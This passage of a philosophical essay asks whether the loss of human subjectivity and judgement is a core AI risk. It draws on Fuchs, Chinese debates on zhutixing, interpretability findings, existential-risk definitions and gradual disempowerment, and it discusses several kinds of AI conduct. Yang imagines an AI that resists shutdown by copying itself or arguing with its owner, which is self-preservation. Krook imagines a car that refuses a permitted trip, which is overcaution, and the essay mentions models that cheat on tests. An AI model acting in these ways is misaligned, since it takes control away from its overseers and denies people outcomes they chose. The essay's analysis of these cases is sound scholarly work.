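The two complaints contradict each other less than they seem to. A teenager can pick up his father's prejudices and ignore his advice. Similarly, a model can learn from its training data to prefer men's job applications and also learn to cheat on tests, which nobody wanted. The lecturer accepts that both complaints could be true, but only if people redefine alignment to include society adapting to what AI reveals.

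His reason is that some technologies matter most for what they reveal. Telescopes helped people see that the Earth was one planet among several, and nobody would know much about climate change without computer models. AI might also reveal unflattering things about people. The lecturer mentions researchers whose study of how AI detects edges in images led them to a previously unidentified mechanism in the human brain that does much the same thing. Someone who insisted that AI should think the way people imagine they think would miss discoveries like this.

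This is a good argument for letting AI change what people believe, but a weaker one for letting it change what they want. Astronomers used telescopes to correct their beliefs about the planets, but they still decided what to look at. The lecturer wants to steer AI towards "viable planetary futures", and somebody has to decide what makes a future viable and for whom. People would have to judge that from a human point of view, even if they gave great weight to coral reefs. The lecturer also calls ethics and alignment research necessary but insufficient, so he objects to the idea that resembling us would make AI good.

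### Living bodies

Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher at Heidelberg, defends the line between persons and machines in *In Defence of the Human Being* (2021). In his view, a person is a living body, not a mind that runs on a brain, and consciousness begins with the feeling of being alive. A baby will die if she isn't kept warm and fed, so cold and hunger matter to her before she can think about them. A program can produce the sentence "I'm cold", but it has no body to keep warm, so it has nothing at stake in this way.

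Hubert Dreyfus, an American critic of AI, also based his argument on the body. The essay in Aeon explains that he argued human intelligence depends on having a body and needs, which let people see what matters in a practical situation, and that machines without them would never match us. Dreyfus was predicting what machines could do, whereas Fuchs's claim is about experience. New AI abilities would therefore not refute Fuchs's claim, or Safranski's claim that AI lacks feelings, but both are hard to test.

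It is easier to believe that living bodies have something to do with feeling than to show that only living bodies can feel. Oak trees are alive, and few people think they feel anything, so life isn't enough by itself. It is harder to say whether life is necessary. An engineer could build a robot that stops working unless it finds its own electricity and repairs its own joints. Fuchs would say that the robot still isn't alive, since an organism continually makes and remakes itself out of what it eats. But he would then need to explain why feeling depends on that process and not on the robot's kind of self-maintenance.

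Fuchs counts foxes as subjects along with humans, so a person can keep Fuchs's line between subject and machine without believing that only humans are subjects.

*Humanism strikes back?* (2025) replies to the posthumanists by arguing that language models reinforce human exceptionalism. If so, Rees and the Antikythera lecturer have misjudged how AI affects people's thinking. The "AI effect" that Santoro and Monin found gives this argument some support. Chatbots are also presented as assistants that offer help, which puts the user in the position of master and may encourage exceptionalism. This doesn't show that human exceptionalism is true, but AI may not weaken people's belief in it as soon as some posthumanists hoped.

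### *Zhutixing*

Chinese philosophers discuss the same line using the word *zhutixing*, which is usually translated as "subjectivity" but has less to do with private feelings than the English word. A *zhuti* is a subject who acts on the world, and a *keti* is the object acted on. The philosopher Li Zehou made *zhutixing* a central term around 1980, when he combined Kant's account of the mind with Marx's interest in labour and tools. A carpenter has *zhutixing* because she sets goals and uses tools to reach them, but the tools themselves don't have it.

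Four recent papers disagree about whether AI could be a subject. Li, Bai and Xiong (2025), in *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reserve that status for human beings. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, want people to think of humans and AI as two subjects. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (roughly, "Rethinking the Continuity of AI"), sees a break between AI as a tool and AI as an agent. Wang and Ma (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, look forward to a society with several kinds of intelligence.

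| | AI today | A much more advanced AI | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A tool | Still a tool, even if self-aware | Hold its makers and users responsible |
| Sun and Wang | A "quasi-subject" | Perhaps an independent ethical being | Accept it as a second subject in principle, but limit its lifespan and reach |
| Yang | Turning from a tool into an agent | A new agent with its own kind of knowledge | Form a contract with it |
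| Wang and Ma | Good at particular tasks | A moral subject if it is self-aware | Prepare for several intelligences to live together |

Li and colleagues begin with the history of philosophy. They find that philosophers from Protagoras, who called man the measure of all things, to Kant and Marx always took the subject to be one or more human beings. This is true, but it does little to show that only humans can be subjects, because none of those philosophers had met another candidate.

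Li and colleagues' description of AI is more relevant. They say it is passive, has no body, follows its instructions, and has no social relations. Some of this is already out of date, because AI agents can now divide a job among themselves and message one another, though Li and colleagues can still reply that a person gave the agents the job.

Li and colleagues also have a good answer to the argument that the law could treat AI as a person because it already treats companies as persons. A company is a group of people who decide and act for it. The principle that every legal subject must have a human being somewhere in it is what Li and colleagues call the bottom line of humanism. An AI that ran entirely by itself would be the first legal person without one. Even the Whanganui River has human guardians who speak for it. This principle is more modest than human supremacy, since it allows people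 to protect rivers and animals and requires only that somebody answer for what happens. A court can delete an AI that has injured someone, but Li and colleagues doubt that this would deter other AI systems or comfort the victim.

They go wrong in arguing that even a future AI with self-awareness would lack dignity because people made it as a tool. A thing's origin doesn't settle what it is. Some parents have had a second child partly so that its cells could save the first. The second child is still a person, and would be even if that had been the parents' only reason.

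Sun and Wang worry that people may already be adjusting their values to AI instead of the other way round. They call this "reverse value alignment" and divide it into three stages. In the first, an AI appears to share human values and people stop checking whether it does, sometimes because a company has advertised it as ethical before anyone has tested it. In the second, people think in ways that suit the machine. For example, a man might learn that a chatbot gives better answers if he lists the facts and leaves out how he feels, and then begin describing his day to his wife in the same way. In the third, people come to value whatever a computer can calculate and neglect the rest. Sun and Wang compare this to Hegel's story of the master who comes to depend on his servant for everything.

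The second stage sounds plausible, and it resembles what happened when people sent chatbots' messages to their partners word for word. But Sun and Wang don't measure any of the stages. They cite research in which a little further training on code made an apparently well-behaved model misbehave in many other ways. That shows how fragile a model's values can be, but it isn't evidence that people are adopting those values.

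It also isn't clear why the solution is to accept AI as a second subject, since reverse alignment could happen with a machine that has no ends of its own. People adjusted to clocks, for example, and began to eat lunch at noon instead of when they were hungry, without concluding that they should recognise clocks as subjects.

Sun and Wang's practical proposals fit awkwardly with the idea of humans and AI as equal subjects. They think human values arose because people die, so they want engineers to give AI systems a limited life too, with abilities that fade over time and caps on computing power and social influence. The caps might be sensible safety measures, but limiting a system's lifespan doesn't make it care about dying. And if AI ever became a full subject, a partnership in which humans decide when it wears out would be unequal. Sun and Wang partly avoid this problem by saying that AI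 is only a quasi-subject for now, and that its equality exists only at the level of ideas.

Yang takes up Rees's idea of a rupture and finds several. He thinks AI's development involves a change from tools to agents, which many people miss because they picture general intelligence and then superintelligence as successively better tools than today's programs. For example, nobody owes a broken kettle an explanation before throwing it away, but an advanced AI might respond to an attempt to switch it off by copying itself elsewhere or trying to talk its owner out of it. The owner would then be dealing with something more like another party than a tool.

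Yang's example from existing technology is less convincing. Google DeepMind's robot model RT-2 can work out which nearby object would serve as a makeshift hammer, and Yang takes this as a sign of some degree of *zhutixing*. But the robot is only choosing a means. The person who told it to knock in a nail had already chosen the end, and choosing ends is the part of *zhutixing* that distinguishes the carpenter from her chisel. An AI that resisted being switched off would be a better example, provided it was pursuing a goal of its own and not just finishing a task it had been set.

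Yang suggests a contract between people and a superintelligence that would benefit both. He also suggests that people may have to trust the superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. These are very different relationships, because people make contracts when they don't trust each other unconditionally. A contract is also little use against a party too powerful to be forced to keep its word. Yang presents both ideas as speculation about possible futures, and he accepts that much of what people say about superintelligence comes from films and anxiety.

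Wang and Ma imagine a virus that threatens to wipe out humanity but doesn't affect dogs. To survive, people have their brains transplanted into dogs' bodies, and the features that used to distinguish people from dogs no longer do. Wang and Ma conclude that the boundary between human and artificial intelligence is equally vague, so no one could ever identify a machine with exactly human intelligence. They infer from this that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

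The inference doesn't work. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but plenty of men are bald. Wang and Ma use this comparison to argue that superintelligence would be easy to recognise despite the vagueness. If a vague boundary doesn't rule out superintelligence, it doesn't rule out human-level machines either. It also isn't a reason to abandon the line between human subjects and machine objects, because two things can differ even when the boundary between them is vague.

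Wang and Ma take their account of moral standing from the American philosopher John Searle, who argued that people create social facts by declaring them. A piece of paper is money because people count it as money. Wang and Ma think humans became moral subjects by declaring that they were, and that a self-aware AI could do the same. But a declaration works only if other people accept it, which is why a man can't become king of France by declaring himself king. If an AI is self-aware, that is a reason to treat it as a moral subject whether or not it declares itself one.

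Wang and Ma hope that a society with many kinds of intelligence would reward cooperation. They contrast it with a society with only one kind, in which each newcomer destroys the last. They list nine kinds of possible member, including enhanced humans, swarms of robots and beings that exist only in virtual worlds. But the number of kinds doesn't determine whether they cooperate. Humans trade with each other despite being one kind, and farmers are usually in conflict with wolves. A stronger party has reason to cooperate with a weaker one if it can gain something from the weaker one or cares what happens to it. Wang and Ma seem to recognise this, since they also want engineers to give AI compassion.

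### Joy, fear and "I don't know what that means"

An AI could have *zhutixing* without feeling anything, if setting ends doesn't require feelings. Whether AI has experiences is a separate question, which two speakers answered very differently when the Vatican launched *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026.

In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, Pope Leo says AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and "do not feel joy or pain". They may simulate empathy, he says, but they don't understand what they produce. Olah, who spoke at the launch, leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. He said the team keeps finding evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added, "I don't know what that means", and called for more discernment.

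Both could be right. A state functionally mirrors fear if it does some of what fear does. In a person, danger causes fear, which makes them look for threats and want to get away. Suppose researchers find a pattern inside a model that appears whenever a user describes taking an overdose, and strengthening it makes the model's answers more cautious. The pattern would then functionally mirror fear. The Pope could accept all of this and still say that the model feels nothing.

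Functionalists think that any state that does the work of a mental state is that mental state. Wang and Ma explain the view with a mousetrap, which is anything that catches mice, whatever it is made of. If pain is similar, then any state that plays the right role between injury and behaviour is pain, whether it occurs in a dog, a person or a computer. On this theory, Olah's team could in principle discover that a model is afraid, but on Fuchs's theory they couldn't, because the model isn't alive. The evidence can't decide between the theories, since both are compatible with the possibility that a model might contain a state that plays the role of fear.

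Even a functionalist should hesitate to attribute fear to a machine, because the machine's states might match only part of the role fear plays in humans. Human fear also speeds up the heart, disrupts sleep and can last for years. There is no agreement on which of these features a state could lack and still be fear.

Training also offers a simpler explanation for why a model would contain something like fear. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and a model can better predict the next line of a story about a frightened child if it keeps track of the child's fear. A novelist does this too, and she can write the scene calmly. Olah himself compares making these systems to bringing a fictional character to life. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves open whether the model feels anything, since Hamlet's grief explains much of what he does without anyone having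 to feel it.

Experiments can still test whether a model's description of its internal state is just a phrase copied from human writing. If researchers alter the state and the description changes to match, it isn't just copied, and this would be a kind of introspection. But an accurate description doesn't show that the model feels anything, just as a car's warning light can correctly indicate low oil without the car feeling anything.

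In *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity*, the economist Michael Strain (2026), a Catholic, wants more evidence and puts the burden of proof on people who believe that AI has introspection or emotions. This is a reasonable place to start, since we don't normally require proof that a machine lacks feelings. But placing the burden there doesn't show that AI lacks them. The Pope's flat denial is also a claim, and a stronger one than saying that the evidence is weak.

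New evidence couldn't easily change Strain's own reasons. He thinks people share with God the ability to know and love themselves, and doubts that AI will ever come close. He also points out that people learn from a few examples and from their families, whereas AI learns from huge amounts of data. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that AI can't feel, since an octopus also learns very differently from a child and may well feel pain.

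Olah, who works for a company that sells AI, opened his address by saying that commercial pressure can conflict with doing the right thing at every leading AI company, including his own. Here the pressure could work in either direction, because customers may like a chatbot that seems to have feelings, but real feelings might be inconvenient for the company.

### Room for another subject

If a machine turned out to be a subject, people might feel that it had taken something from them. The essay in Aeon, which follows Kant and Hegel in holding that freedom makes human beings unique, instead looks forward to machines that are also free and "might join us in the pursuit of truth, beauty and right". Humans would then be as free as before, though no longer unique in being free.

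Experience also isn't diminished when others have it. One person's toothache doesn't hurt less because someone else has one. When a couple have a second baby, their first child may mind a great deal that she is no longer an only child, but she is no less their daughter. People who have thought of themselves as the only beings who can reason about right and wrong might feel a similar jealousy if AI could do so too, and their self-understanding would change even if they lost nothing else.

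Setting ends is different, because ends can conflict. Suppose the residents of a town with one reservoir are used to arguing about how much water should go to farms and how much to gardens. If an AI in a nearby data centre has ends of its own and needs the water for cooling, the residents can no longer settle the matter by asking only what they want. They are still subjects in the Chinese sense of the word, but they have to share the reservoir with another subject. Any newcomer to the town has this effect on a small scale. The effect is more serious if the newcomer is much more powerful than everyone else, even if the newcomer feels nothing.

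Owners of AI systems would lose most directly if the line were dropped. A company that now runs an AI all night and deletes it in the morning might have to ask whether it had the right to. Giving up that practice would be expensive, but if the AI was a subject all along, the company never had a right to it.

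## Whether the loss is a core risk of AI

Suppose a civil servant, Priya, is listing the core risks of AI for her government. She has included engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids, and AI systems that nobody can switch off. A colleague asks her to add the loss of human subjectivity. Priya agrees that it would be a pity if people stopped making up their own minds, but she doesn't think every regrettable outcome belongs on the list.

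There is no agreed test for what makes a risk core. The four tests below don't come from any of the writers discussed here, and Priya's colleagues could reasonably choose others.

1. The loss is bad in itself, and not only because of what it leads to.
2. It can happen without the other major risks.
3. It is large and hard to reverse.
4. A theory of AI risk that left it out would miss something that is at stake.

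An engineered pandemic passes all four tests. Fraud with cloned voices is common and cruel, but a theory that already covers fraud does not need to cover it separately.

The loss of subjectivity is a *theoretical* risk, meaning that people have identified it mainly by argument. Police reports document cases of voice-cloning fraud, but nobody has recorded a society that lost the ability to judge for itself because of AI. The experiments on reliance show only how some people behave with a chatbot or a planning system. A theoretical risk can still be real. The physicist Leo Szilard worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. But such predictions can also be wrong, as was the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

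### A desirable future

The most serious label available is "existential risk". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, under which such a risk would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The chapter argues that this is needlessly strict, since an event could cause suffering across the planet and still fall into a lesser category. In a later version of the definition, Bostrom wrote of the potential for "future desirable development".

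Neither version of Bostrom's definition mentions human beings. Suppose that in two hundred years people live comfortably and approve whatever AI systems recommend, while the systems do physics and write symphonies, have experiences, and enjoy what they do. Intelligent life from Earth would then be doing very well. Losing the human-centred perspective would be an existential catastrophe only if a desirable future has to be desirable in human terms, for instance because humans must do some of the judging. Bostrom's wording doesn't settle whether it does, so anyone who believes this has to argue for it.

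Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, quotes two other definitions that give different results. Hilary Greaves's definition refers to the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". If the human future is worth 100 points, the loss of people's judging for themselves isn't existential if that contributes 5 of the points, but is if it contributes 60. Herman Cappelen and two co-authors count "loss of autonomy", alongside extinction, as one way for humanity not to survive. The loss could therefore qualify directly under their definition, though listing it with extinction doesn't show that the two are equally bad.

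Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions also require a loss to be permanent, but the residents of the imagined town can stop using their assistants whenever they like. The tests above require only that a loss be hard to reverse, so a risk could be core without being existential.

### Who "we" are

What a risk to "us" means depends on what we are. Sauchelli compares two views. *Animalists* think that each of us is a human organism. On the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self, which persists because of things such as memories, plans and character. Many people think that if a surgeon could move a woman's brain into another body, she would go with her brain, which suggests that they think of themselves as minds.

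These theories differ on which futures still include us. If only conscious, silicon-based AI systems survived, an animalist would have to say we were extinct. A supporter of the psychological approach could say some of us were still there, provided minds like ours don't need living brains. If an accident wiped out everyone's memories but left their bodies healthy, the animalist would say we had survived, while someone who thinks memory makes us who we are would call it an existential catastrophe. Sauchelli doubts that today's AI systems could be some of us, because he isn't convinced that a digital system can have the right kind of consciousness. He adds that people might still owe such systems moral consideration.

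He doesn't discuss a population that has stopped judging for itself, but his distinction helps with that case. An animalist would say that everyone in it still exists. On some psychological theories, a self needs a certain structure, such as a will or the makings of a moral agent, so people who lost all judgement might cease to exist. But the loss would have to be nearly total, and it would have to be abrupt, because psychological theories usually allow for slow change. On these theories, a woman of sixty who shares hardly any beliefs with the girl she was at six is still the same person, because each year connects to the next. The grandson in the town never learned to write a difficult letter, so he can't have ceased to exist by losing that ability. Even on the psychological approach, then, this looks more like something bad happening to us than like our end.

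Other writers include more in their definition of "human". Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Sauchelli discusses, defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". Pellecchia (2025), in *The Future of AI. Extinction or Death of the Human?*, defines the human as an animal that lives through symbols and knows it will die, and argues that the human in this sense could die out while the species survives. He describes a grieving Korean mother, Jang Ji-sung, who met a virtual-reality copy of her dead daughter, and he fears that such copies will take away people's encounter with death. KunYuan, who founded a small AI company in Singapore, uses "subjecthood death" for a similar outcome, in which bodies, offices and elections would carry on but human beings would no longer be the ones forming judgements or shaping their future.

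If we accept these definitions, humanity could end with everybody still alive, but how bad that would be doesn't follow from the definitions. If we defined humans as the animals that cook over fires, a complete switch to microwaves would count as our extinction. Jang's meeting with the copy also seems to have comforted her, which is hard to describe as the death of the human.

### Losing control slowly

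*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. They think economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a vicious ideology needs living believers.

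If AI does the work and the fighting, and its profits pay the taxes, nobody needs people for these things. People also become less able to steer society deliberately, because they can't put pressure on an employer by striking if nobody employs them. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil money, where governments can listen less to citizens because they don't need to tax them. Losses in one area also spread to others. For example, a company that has replaced its staff can spend the savings on lobbying. Some remedies make things worse. If the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

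In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer while controlling less and less of what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't secure even land, energy and food, and might die out.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people would lose their autonomy even to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that always acted for humanity's good. As the AGI improved, it would make less sense for people to decide for themselves and do worse, so they would let it choose their dinners, jobs and partners, and would lose the skill of choosing. Institutions would then begin to resist human decisions, and the change would become hard to reverse.

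Driving is Krook's most persuasive example. He cites a study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for injury and 88 per cent fewer for property damage than human drivers. Given figures like these, perhaps people should stop driving. He then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining. The owner is safer at home but did not get to make the decision.

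Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, an arrangement in which an American court puts a guardian in charge of someone's money and life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years. Her father controlled her finances and schedule while she toured the world, and in 2021 she told the judge that she just wanted her life back.

Krook thinks an AGI would be justified in becoming humanity's guardian because people would make worse decisions than it would. But courts appoint guardians for people who can't manage their own affairs. It isn't enough that someone else could manage them better. An accountant may be far better with money than the young couple next door, but no court would give him control of their bank account. The couple might choose to give it to him, and AI is more likely to gain control that way. Krook also claims that no reward can make up for losing autonomy.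 That is too broad, because people who take jobs give up some autonomy for pay, but he needs the claim to hold only for the loss of nearly all autonomy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such writers describe a society sliding towards disaster, where nobody fights back and feedback only makes things worse. But people act on what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their savings, and people who believe that AI will run their lives may strike, vote or riot long before it does. Krook's own example supports Jedlička, since fans campaigned for years under the slogan #FreeBritney and the court eventually freed her.

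This is a good reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable or irreversible. It applies more to Krook than to Kulveit and colleagues, who think people can still intervene and suggest several ways to do so. Resistance also depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. Spears knew she had lost control of her life and said so in court.

### Four islands

People could lose control but keep their judgement, or lose their judgement but keep control. The table gives four versions of what happens on an imaginary island where the cod are running out and somebody has to decide whether to close the fishing grounds for ten years.

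| | Islanders keep their judgement and self-understanding | Islanders lose them |
|---|---|---|
| **They keep control** | They study an AI's forecasts, argue for a month and vote for closure. | They vote for closure because their assistants advise it. Nobody can say why it is right. |
| **They lose control** | A system on the mainland closes the grounds. They argue about it and can't change it. | The system closes the grounds. It doesn't occur to anyone to ask about it. |

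In the case where the islanders keep everything else, the AI still knows more about cod than any of them. They have lost their standing as the experts on cod, and perhaps an old skipper has lost some pride, but it is hard to find anything else wrong.

If people lose only control, they suffer the old wrong of being ruled without their consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence in the states around them although their art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever. People in this position can say what they have lost, teach it to their children and take the government to court.

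If the islanders lose both, their welfare depends entirely on the system. They eat well and feel fine as long as it provides for them, but if it stops, they won't understand what has gone wrong and couldn't do anything about it even if they did.

The version where they keep control but lose judgement matters most for Priya's list, because it involves no takeover and no poverty. KunYuan describes offices like this, where a person still clicks "confirm" but an AI has already defined the problem, picked the evidence and ranked the options. Suppose the advice is right and the cod come back. A fisherman who had to sell his boat asks a councillor why. She reads him the reason her assistant wrote, but she can't tell whether it is a good one, and when he objects she has to ask the assistant. He has lost his boat to a decision that nobody on the island really made. Nobody has asked whether the islanders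 still want to be a fishing island either, and they have come to think of themselves as people who approve plans.

People can lose their judgement and still have control in an ordinary sense. The islanders could reverse the closure tomorrow by a show of hands, which people can't do after a takeover. There is some force in the objection that the islanders have lost control too, since a driver with a working brake who can't tell when the car is going too fast is hardly in control of it. The islanders' control also may not last, because people who can't tell good reasons from bad ones are easy to take power from.

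### Core, derivative or ill-formed

One argument for calling the loss a core risk is that people need judgement to notice any other loss. If their wages fall or their votes stop counting, somebody has to see it and object. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could weaken the usual ways of correcting course, and could cause kinds of harm that people can't recognise in advance.

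The comparison doesn't show that losing judgement is bad in itself. People want smoke alarms because of fires, and a dead alarm would be no loss in a house that couldn't burn. Similarly, if judgement mattered only as an alarm, losing it would be bad only because of the danger. The islanders could also use other alarms, such as a few trained inspectors or a second AI that checks the first.

But a smoke alarm only detects fires, and people have already decided that fires are bad. Before anyone could build an alarm for the island's way of life, somebody would have to decide what counts as damage to it, including whether an island where everyone is safe and nobody goes to sea is better or worse than it was. If the islanders leave that to the second AI, they have handed over the same decision again. Better monitoring can replace a good deal of human judgement, but people would still have to decide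 what to monitor for.

On the rival view, the loss is derivative, meaning that it does harm only through lost control or lost welfare. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI disasters, fits this view. It treats lost autonomy as a step on the way to disaster, in which AI displaces workers, people lose autonomy, and they eventually can't afford what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues lean the same way when they discuss a culture in which AI systems are people's artists, advisers and romantic partners. They call it "not obviously bad in and of itself" and worry mainly that people would be less able to steer their culture.

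Someone who holds this view can ask what the fisherman has left to complain about if the cod return, he gets a fair price for his boat, and he likes his new job better. One answer comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in. Some may only be afraid of the tank, or attached to the life they have. But if the others have a good reason to refuse, people care about what they actually do and not just how their lives feel.

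A defender of the derivative verdict can accept this and reply that judging for oneself is part of living well, so the harm is still a harm to welfare. This reply saves the verdict by broadening the meaning of "welfare". Priya's department measures welfare by income, health and reported satisfaction, and the islanders would do well on all three. A theory of risk that used these measures would miss what had happened to them, whether or not philosophers called it a loss of welfare.

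Priya's colleague may also have named more than one risk. KunYuan complains that when people talk about protecting "humanity", they switch between meaning a population, a set of preferences, the bearers of rights, a set of institutions and a potential. "The human-centred perspective and human subjectivity" is open to the same complaint, since it covers three senses and four parts.

It can make sense to group problems that share causes and treatments, as doctors do when they class heart attacks and strokes as cardiovascular disease. The things grouped in Priya's colleague's phrase mostly don't share causes or remedies. People lose judgement by delegating, but they lose standing through how others treat them. Joan's insurer sent her home too early after her stroke, and writing her own letters wouldn't have got her any more rehabilitation.

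Priya gets very different results when she applies the tests to each part. Losing rank isn't bad in itself if human worth never depended on it. Singer and Williams disagree about whether losing priority would be bad, so a government can't simply list it as a loss. AI does little to threaten people's experience unless it kills or replaces them, and the list already includes those risks. Self-understanding could get worse while everything else went well, but the effects researchers have measured so far are small and mixed. Losing standing is bad, though a list that includes rights violations covers much of it. Losing the human standpoint, as far as people can lose it, is a loss of judgement.

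That leaves judgement, especially about which ends to pursue. Anyone who thinks that how life feels isn't all that matters should agree that losing this judgement is bad in itself. The island example shows that people can lose it even without a takeover or poverty. The loss would be large if most of a generation never learned to decide what they wanted.

The least certain part is whether the loss would be hard to reverse. The Greeks lost writing after their palaces fell around 1200 BC and went without it for about four centuries. They recovered it by borrowing an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who still had writing. A country that lost the habit of judgement could relearn it from its neighbours in the same way, as long as they hadn't lost it too.

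The complaint about bundling is justified for her colleague's phrase, but Priya could instead write "people stop deciding for themselves what their lives and societies are for". If her department then widens its definition of welfare to include this, the entry becomes formally derivative, but she still needs it.

### If nobody minds

The islanders may not mind any of this. In thirty years, the councillor may not miss arguing about cod at all. If the people who have supposedly lost something don't regret it, it is hard to say whom the loss is bad for.

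Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person has it because her options have shrunk. Aesop's fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows, although the widows generally had harder lives. The widows seem to have got used to expecting little, so their lack of complaint was poor evidence that they were well.

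Krook uses the example of the happy slave. Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved people were happy, and Northern visitors heard them singing in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that "Slaves sing most when they are most unhappy." Krook concludes that nobody can be truly happy without freedom. But Douglass was correcting a mistake about how people felt. If the islanders are secretly miserable, concern for their welfare already covers them. To show that autonomy matters in itself, Krook has to suppose that they really are happy and then say what is wrong, and the fisherman's unanswered question is better evidence for that than the islanders' mood.

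Plenty of adaptation is healthy. A man who loses a leg may take up swimming and come to love it, and few people today are sorry that they can't ride a horse. A preference is more suspect when the person has never known the alternative, or when someone else profits from that person not wanting the alternative. Both could be true of the grandson in the town if his assistant comes from a company that charges a monthly fee.

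John Stuart Mill thought that we should compare two pleasures by asking people who have known both. The grandson could write his own letters for a year and then choose. If most people who tried this went back to their assistants and could say why, there would be less reason to think that they had lost much by using them. If most kept writing, their earlier contentment would look more like the fox's. The test is imperfect, because a year of practice changes what a person likes, but it is fairer than relying on the grandson's contentment or on the regret that people feel today on his behalf, which may only be attachment to the way they happen to live.

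### The charge of distraction

Priya's minister objects more bluntly that an engineered virus could kill millions of people, and that officials working on subjectivity aren't checking laboratories. KunYuan, who argues the case about subjecthood more forcefully than most, accepts that extinction is the baseline risk and doesn't dispute its seriousness. People killed by a virus can't exercise judgement either, so anyone who cares about human judgement has a reason to want the virus stopped first.

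The minister is right where the two risks compete for the same thing, such as her own attention or time in parliament. They compete less elsewhere. For example, the teachers and psychologists who would study whether pupils can argue without an assistant wouldn't otherwise be screening DNA orders. Some remedies take few resources, as when one member of the hospital's radiation staff made it a rule to plan one case a week by hand. Security also depends on judgement, because somebody has to be able to doubt an AI when it reports that a laboratory is safe.

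A core risk doesn't have to be urgent, so Priya could list this one and give it a small budget. But slow risks are easy to keep putting off, because waiting one more year never seems to do much harm.

### What would change the answer

Because the risk is theoretical, Priya should know in advance what evidence would make her take it more or less seriously. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of big corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much of popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. These mostly measure influence. Islanders who keep their votes and follow their assistants' advice could look healthy on several of them, so researchers would need other measures too.

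These observations would raise confidence that people are losing their judgement and that the loss would be hard to undo:

- Researchers follow the same people for years and find that they get worse at explaining their own choices about work, family or politics when they can't consult an AI.
- People take advice about what to want as readily as advice about tax, even when it conflicts with values they stated earlier.
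- Officials who approve AI recommendations can't explain them an hour later, and the public stops asking them to.
- Insurers, employers or courts start to refuse decisions that people make without AI.
- People who give up their assistants still struggle to decide things a year or two later.

These would lower it:

- Adults who grew up with AI reason as well without it as their parents did at the same age.
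- People hand over chores freely but keep decisions about ends, or take them back when the stakes rise.
- Campaigns to win decisions back from AI succeed, as Jedlička's account would lead one to expect.
- Assistants that ask questions leave people better at defending their views alone.
- People who have lived both ways mostly prefer to delegate, and give reasons that hold up when others press them.

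Several of these comparisons need figures from before people came to rely on AI, which the hospital study lacked. To avoid the same gap, researchers will have to test both adults and schoolchildren soon, starting with the schoolchildren.
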